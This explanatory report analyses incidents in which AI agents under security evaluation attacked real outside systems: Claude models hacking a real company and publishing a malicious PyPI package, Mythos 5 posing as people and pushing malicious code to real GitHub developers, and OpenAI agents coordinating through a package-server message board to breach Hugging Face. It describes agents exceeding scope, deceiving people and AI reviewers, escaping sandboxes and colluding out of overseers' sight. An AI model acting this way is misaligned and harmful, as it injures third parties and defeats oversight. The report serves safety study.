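Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. Irregular's background check had missed a real company with almost the same name, whose web application was open to the internet. Opus 4.7 attacked that application in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users (433 by its own count), read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

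Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from, and wait for the fictional company's machines to install it. Anthropic thinks some version of this plan may have been the intended solution, but only inside a simulation. Opening a PyPI account took Mythos 5 more than a thousand actions. It tried dozens of ways to get an email address and a phone number, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

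Early in this effort, Mythos 5 ran into bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and the systems gave the year as 2026. It took both as signs that the environment was staged, but the certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

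PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. An outsider later traced the upload independently. In *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026) describes finding a post by a user called Boyd in an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the web. Boyd had correctly named the package in a document written about a month earlier.

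The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its task as intended when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, reached the internet and ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and assumed that the machines near its original target had been set up for other competitors. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. About 200 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

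Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness caused the command to fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found the same route to the internet as the research model and got into a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance.

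The flag was never on the outside machines that Opus 4.7, the research model and Opus 4.6 attacked, so in the simple model of the agent's choice, the workaround's real chance of success, *w*, was zero. The agents acted because they overestimated *w*, and their attacks harmed third parties.

### From one explanation to two alignment failures

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models arguably had good reason to treat what they found as simulated, because they had been told they were offline. It also noted that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised the target was real.

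By 31 August, Anthropic had added two alignment failures to its explanation, which still included a failure of operational security. The first was motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence to support a conclusion one already wants. The second was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, kept both and renamed the first "biased reasoning".

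Motivated reasoning differs from an honest mistake because the errors lean in one direction. It also differs from lying, because the agent may accept its own conclusion. To separate it from recklessness, split the cost *c* in the small model into two parts. Let *b* be the agent's estimate of the probability that its next step will harm an outsider who has not agreed to it, and *h* the weight the agent gives to such harm. Then *c* = *bh*, and an agent with no honest route left attacks when

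*w* − *bh* > 0

| Agent, with *w* at 0.9 | *b* | *h* | *w* − *bh* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an honest estimate | 0.5 | 9 | −3.6 | stops |
| Careful, with motivated reasoning | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 | attacks |
| Reckless, with an honest estimate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | attacks |
| Reckless, but certain of harm | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | stops |

Motivated reasoning lowers *b*, while recklessness is a low *h*. Either can lead to the same attack, but the agents respond differently to evidence. A careful agent should stop once it accepts that its target may well be real, while a reckless agent will carry on until it is almost certain the target is real.

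### How the models read the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real network by showing separate copies of the model the result of each action in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, that way.

Part of this gap is legitimate, because the copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet, and an agent that trusts such a prompt should demand more evidence before rejecting it. But that trust should not last long. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, seven of them make the real internet the more likely explanation, because 2⁷ is 128 and the starting odds were 99 to 1. In practice the signs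 overlap, so an agent would need more than seven, but Mythos 5 carried on for more than 1,800 actions.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even though the evidence for this kept growing. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it settled on the PyPI plan, in about 15% by action 250, and in close to none when it published the package. A prior belief that it was in a simulation can explain why the model was slow to recognize the possibility, but not why its recognition declined.

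Other results suggest that the answers depended on more than the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it conceded some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it would go ahead at those odds, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

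The research model was less extreme. It spent about 50,000 tokens (small units of text) on whether the internet was simulated, and some of what it saw looked artificial, such as replies that seemed too fast for a real connection. It judged 31% of the evidence to be real, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each item alone. When Anthropic re-ran this part of the transcript, the model again concluded in 75% of the runs that the internet was simulated. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias every time the researchers asked.

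Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states. One of its tools translates activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, into plain English. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of those the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. For some of the model's later answers, the tool described the model as building a justification for continuing. That description may only reflect the text, since the model was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation. The tool can also produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

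### Whether belief drove the attacks

To test whether these beliefs caused the attacks, the researchers edited what the models had seen shortly before an attack, reran the models from that point and counted how often they went ahead with the attack.

| Model | What it took the target to be | Edit with little effect on the attack | Edit that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | a real company taking part in the exercise | a record of a business several years old (action against the site went from 69% to 67%) | a note from the operator prohibiting access (0%) |
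| Mythos 5 | a simulation | technical signs of a live system (about 45% with or without them) | a plain statement that the host was on the public internet (0% by the original route) |
| Internal research model | a simulation | a neutral sentence inserted into its reasoning (it backed off in 14% of runs) | a sentence in its reasoning stating that the target was real (it backed off in 100%) |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. It already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It assumed that it was allowed to attack because the site was reachable and had the right name, and when Anthropic re-ran the key moments, it questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of them. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut the rate of any action against it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. In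 the terms used above, the banner raised *b*, because a real company is a victim only if it has not agreed to take part. Opus 4.7 had not asked unprompted who had authorised the attack, but when the researchers asked, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Mythos 5 fits the reckless pattern more closely. Just before it committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs of a live system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often as without them. In one of these runs it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an unambiguous statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs. These results show that the doubts it stated didn't change what it did, but they don't determine *h*, because the model could say a target might be real while thinking that unlikely.

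Momentum may explain some of this. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since reading it. Those three turns probably did not change whether the model believed the network was real. They apparently weakened the reminder's effect, which suggests that an agent deep in an attack tends to continue regardless of what it believes.

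The research model rarely repeated its decision to stop, which had looked like the most encouraging result in July. When Anthropic re-ran the transcript from the moment the model recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are strongly correlated, a run that continues past the first ten actions might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

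Permission to quit had a much larger effect. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run, it then gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task, but the command did not work. Both results fit the small model's prediction about the value of an honest report, *s*. They also suggest that these two agents attacked outsiders partly because their harness gave them no usable way to stop.

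### Newer models in simulated copies

Anthropic also built simulated exercises from scratch, because a model given an edited transcript may continue the misbehaviour already in it. One was a capture-the-flag challenge that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

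These models are an improvement on Mythos 5, but the results don't show steady progress across generations, since the older Opus 4.7 scored 22%. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a trend. Anthropic calls it an anomaly in how often it used the idea of a simulation to excuse destructive actions, and found no single cause in the model's training.

The rates mean little outside the test because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5, like the newer models, did harm only when it had reasoned that something in the scenario was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, it thought only the people it dealt with were fake, taking them for bots or actors. The newer models' lower rates could reflect better values or a better ability to tell when they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point for AISI's own test, according to XenoSpectrum's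 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A second set of simulations gave agents ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing their sandbox or breaking out of it. As in the October cases, nobody had told the agents to hack anything. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

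### How far the test setup explains the attacks

Irregular and some journalists still defend an operational explanation. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also attacked real systems during Irregular's tests, and Irregular says the disclosures all concern the same underlying issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this changes what the events mean. On this view, a model that behaves aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do, and the failure was in the containment.

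The experiments partly support this. Clear instructions, accurate information or a working exit would have prevented most of the harm, and a closed connection would have prevented all of it. The incidents were also rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

Irregular also argues that the attack on the company with the matching name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the site lacked common protections and most advanced models could have exploited it easily. That argument concerns capability, which affects *w*, but has no bearing on how much weight a model gives to harming a stranger. The similar behavior of several developers' models doesn't clear any of them either, since we would also expect it if the disposition were widespread.

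Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its incidents came from a different scenario. The coincidence of names can explain only the Opus 4.7 case, and the setup as a whole does not fully explain that case because Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company.

The open connection was therefore necessary for all four incidents, but the models were not equally to blame. Opus 4.6 was the least to blame, because it broke its target by accident and tried eight times to stop, although it never questioned whether it was allowed to enter the machines it found. Mythos 5 was the most to blame, because it recognized that the action would be wrong if the internet was real, then dismissed the evidence that it was. Anthropic's August position, which blames both the setup and the models, fits the evidence better than its July position.

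Motivated reasoning also makes agents harder to oversee. Anthropic ran the transcripts through one of its automated monitors, which reads an agent's chain of thought along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it, too, accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half. For the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A monitor therefore needs evidence from both the reasoning and the actions, and it cannot assume that an agent's account of its situation is true.

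Nearly all of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which made the models. In September, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR had not published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate, lighter review based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. For now, outsiders can compare Anthropic's interpretation with a published transcript only for Mythos 5.

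## The UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access

In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompt wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and some of them used this to dismiss signs that their targets were real. In July 2026, AISI ran security tests that deliberately gave agents internet access. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, again targeted real people, and this time a false statement about internet access cannot explain why.

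The model could still be confused about where the exercise ended. Its target was a fictional network that AISI had built, but it could reach real websites from there. AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### The task and the stated scope

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs, including 43 of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise with reduced safeguards, and AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools.

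The instructions put some systems out of bounds, and in some runs these mistakenly included the network that the intended solution depended on. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), this happened because agents on the harder range sometimes received the instructions for the other one. The comment also quotes a line from AISI's standing instructions: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". An agent with the faulty prompt was therefore under pressure to keep trying a task that looked impossible within the rules.

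The agents had no explicit instructions about what not to do on the internet, according to the legal news service Out-Law, which cites AISI's technical report. AISI had not prohibited social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) either. It said such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

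The most serious action was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

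The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has since searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

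### The attack on a GitHub project

Anthropic's October assessment focuses on the run that contained the supply-chain attack, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises it in detail. The prompt in this run contained AISI's mistake. Mythos 5 first tried approaches that followed the rules, but these failed.

The agent then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. It concluded that the machine downloaded software from there, so malicious code placed in the right project would eventually reach the machine. It searched for a likely project and chose one without adequately checking that the project was related to the machine. The project belonged to developers who had no connection to the test.

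Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks by disguising where its connection came from. It submitted the malicious code as a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) and emailed the maintainers while posing as a person. An outside developer used a sandbox to run other code that the model had uploaded, then warned the maintainers that it was malicious.

The warning gave Mythos 5 evidence that real people were involved and a chance to stop. Instead, it created another false identity to vouch for the change. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that it told a maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". According to XenoSpectrum, when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainers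 never approved the change, and the run ended when the model used up its computing allowance.

Anthropic considers the case about as serious as the PyPI attack. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty prompt left it little chance of success, but it judged the dishonesty worse. Anthropic had not seen such social engineering of real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

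Anthropic also examined the other eight runs. In six of them, XenoSpectrum reports, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the test's own computer. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to embed instructions to steer the reviewer. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. None of this is known to have compromised a system.

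### Two sets of re-enactments

Anthropic replayed the GitHub run many times without real internet access. Starting from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. When replays started in the middle or late stages of the attack, the model stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in only 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum", which would also fit how a scope reminder stopped working within a few turns in its re-enactments of the PyPI case.

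AISI published its own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day. The study used a routine step called compaction, in which a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Mythos 5's summary described real people with words such as "persona" and its surroundings as a "sim", so the model could treat a mistaken guess as an established fact later in the run.

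The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. They then took the summary from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In one set of trials, the model carried on with the task using simulated tools. In another, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

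With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. Of the other six models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

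Anthropic's drop from 83% to 13% seems to conflict with AISI's finding that added information made no difference. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's edit worked early in the run but hardly worked late, and AISI's trials started after the model had chosen its victim and written its code. The edits also differed in that Anthropic inserted a thought about harm into the model's reasoning, while AISI supplied facts from which the model still had to draw that conclusion.

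Agents often attacked without any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in between 11% and 57% of the transcripts with an attack, depending on which of the models AISI compared was used. In the small model of the agent's choice, where the cost is *c* = *bh*, the agent weighs the harm before it acts. An agent that never considers harm behaves as if *c* were zero, even if, when asked, it would sensibly estimate *b*, the probability of harm, and care about the result. This would explain why an agent can answer a direct question about harm well without that affecting what it does during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

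### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often the models' answers used 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. That argument is circular because it assumes that the attack was authorised.

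Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a true conclusion are more likely to be sound. The comparison with less capable Claude models is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than they did about the same facts, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its errors. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without evidence to support the change.

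### Where Anthropic and AISI differ

AISI and Anthropic both accept that AISI's set-up contributed to the episode, and both also found a failure in the model. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". The two organisations did not reach their conclusions fully independently, because they shared and discussed their findings. Both also relied on Claude models to simulate the tools and classify the results. Each had something to lose, since AISI had run the test and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

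Anthropic and AISI differ over why newer Claude models do better. In Anthropic's replays, none of the newer models, which included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, started the attack more than 13% of the time, and Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, partly because of a broader test that it had used in September to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which places a model in 100 different simulated security exercises, each starting from a summary of failed attempts, and records whether the model attacks an outsider.

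| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
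| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well because of it, so AISI cannot tell whether the newer models would be equally restrained outside a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with a real target.

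GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical. In the terms of the small model, GPT-5.5's workaround had a low chance of success, *w*, so a more capable agent with the same aversion to rule-breaking might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

AISI recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real developer was simulated, so such statements do not reliably show whether a model would hold back in reality.

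### What nine runs can support

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 on this challenge could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. But some agents reused what an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so the runs were not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater than that range.

The evidence for a difference between the two main models is somewhat stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of 35 runs. If both models were equally prone to this, received the same mix of instructions and ran independently, a split this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol would occur about 2% of the time. The simulated exercises also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, with rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

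The 83% from Anthropic's replays is consistent with the 21%, because the replays start from a transcript in which the model was already on course for the GitHub attack. The 83% measures how often Mythos 5 continues from there. The 21% also depends on how often a run gets that far, and many of the 43 runs may never have done so. Neither figure gives a rate for ordinary coding or office work, since every run was a hacking exercise with the filters off.

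### How much the wording of the scope mattered

The faulty prompt cannot fully explain why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in some runs with adequate instructions. Mythos 5 also did not reliably obey the limits it was given. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of the ten runs where its prompt wrongly ruled out the intended route, the model tried to attack that route anyway. This harmed nobody because the route was part of the exercise, but the model had no permission to use it.

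When Järviniemi and colleagues added a clear prohibition, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", to the summary that already contained their 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 trials instead of all of them. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that such a rule would normally appear in the prompt, where it might influence a model more.

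A list of forbidden systems also cannot cover everyone outside the exercise. In a few answers, Mythos 5 took the maintainer's absence from the exclusion list as a sign that they were part of the exercise. A rule that permits only named systems would close that gap, although the PyPI re-enactments suggest that its effect could fade during a long run.

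## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In AISI's test, a few agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left on GitHub. About two weeks before that, between 11 and 13 July 2026, some 700 of OpenAI's agents together broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another while each took its own security test.

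Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, some of them private. It also processes the datasets that users upload so that visitors can browse them on the site. This processing gave the agents a way in, because Hugging Face's own machines opened files from outsiders.

### The test and the two models

The agents were taking *ExploitGym*, a test that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built from 898 real software flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent receives a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program. The agent has to develop the input into a working exploit, an attack that runs code the attacker has no right to run, and use that code to read the flag.

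In the published version of the test, an agent succeeds only if it captures the flag and an AI judge, after reading the transcript, finds that it used the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but got only 120 of them through the intended flaw. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks in the two hours allowed.

Some tasks are probably impossible, because not every flaw can be turned into an exploit. The test's creators put the share at roughly 30 to 40%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This may be because OpenAI's own scorer accepted any correct flag, so a model could pass an "impossible" task in another way.

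Two models took part in the break-in. One was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which is publicly available but ran here with reduced safeguards. Wijk and colleagues (two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research) estimate that the internal model powered about 95% of the agents involved.

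### The package server

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore let them use Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The server downloaded software from the internet and kept copies for the agents. It was also connected to a great many sandboxes that were supposed to be separate, so an agent that gained control of it could reach both the internet and other sandboxes.

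Agents had already misused the server during training in May. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server, and over the following days they used it to run their own commands. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the server as a message board and to move through the network, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

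By late on 4 July, the agents' traffic had overloaded the server and it went down. Security staff investigated the next day and found the break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' login credentials and replaced the server, erasing the messages. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

A different team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some unauthorised internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what communication between agents might mean. Their repair closed the known way into the server but did not address why agents kept attacking it. The same test then restarted with a similar server.

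### How separate agents came to share a message board

After the restart, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server within the first minutes of 8 July (all times are UTC). By that afternoon, some were leaving each other messages on the server.

The most important board began at about 23:00 that evening with an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. According to a reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, the agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw affected only data that the program then threw away. While exploring the package server for another way to succeed, it noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents were using the same server. A folder's name can hold a short message that any agent listing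 the folders will see. PHASEONE10841 created a folder and used its name to ask for ideas.

Other stuck agents that were searching the same server soon found the request and copied the method. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The raw record has 1.2 million entries because the agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of folder names.

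If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that joined the board were at most 6% of them. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to explore the server, so the 1,200 were not a random sample. Once on the board, an agent usually took part in whatever the others were doing. About 58% of the agents that ever used the board (700 of 1,200) joined the attack, but some of the others had finished their runs before it began. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined the attack.

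The agents on the board also became somewhat organised. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents created personal mailboxes and adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. None of this worked reliably. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.

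Even so, the agents together did things that one agent could not have done. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer handles that answer. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended. This could only help other agents, and it put their own results at risk.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset. The agent posted them on the board, where any other agent could get them.

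Early on 11 July, the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its own confidential data, including credentials for the production systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. Just after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. OpenAI reports that the agents went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours.

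At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since no agent had mentioned a budget about to run out. The remaining agents carried on with less coordination until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Because the attack lost its coordinators partly by chance, its final extent is a poor guide to how far the agents could have gone.

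OpenAI gives the fullest account of what they reached:

- The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets, and took full control of at least one of the underlying servers.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They obtained private benchmark files, including a 731 MB file from CyberGym, a related security test that supplied many of ExploitGym's tasks.
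- They read limited internal data and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system.

Agents also put some of the private data in public places. One agent encrypted a 16 MB CyberGym archive and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruder spent the first two days preparing on other people's systems. It was inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to the company figure quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to the company's summary, which Schneier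 (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The intruder also read some operational records of search queries.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. The agents had enough access to try. They altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged the change and it never reached the live service. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against reading too much into such findings, because a log that shows no bulk copying does not prove that nothing left the company.

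### Modal's customer, "Organization 1" and other accounts

The agents reached Hugging Face through a container they had taken over, rather than directly from OpenAI's network. On 9 July, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found a CyberGym application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. It took control of the application's container (the closed-off environment it ran in) but found nothing there that helped with its task. The agents kept the container and used it to reach the internet and, later, Hugging Face.

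Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way" and that the customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The first step is therefore a borderline case of hacking, since there was no login to get past. Using the customer's sandboxes to attack a third company is much harder to excuse.

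"Organization 1" is OpenAI's label for an unnamed service that stores software for its users. On 9 July the agents found one user's credentials in a public archive of leaked text. Until 13 July they used the user's account to store stolen credentials, data and attack files. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of this account. The credentials were public, but their owner had not given anyone permission to use them, so this case clearly counts as getting past a login.

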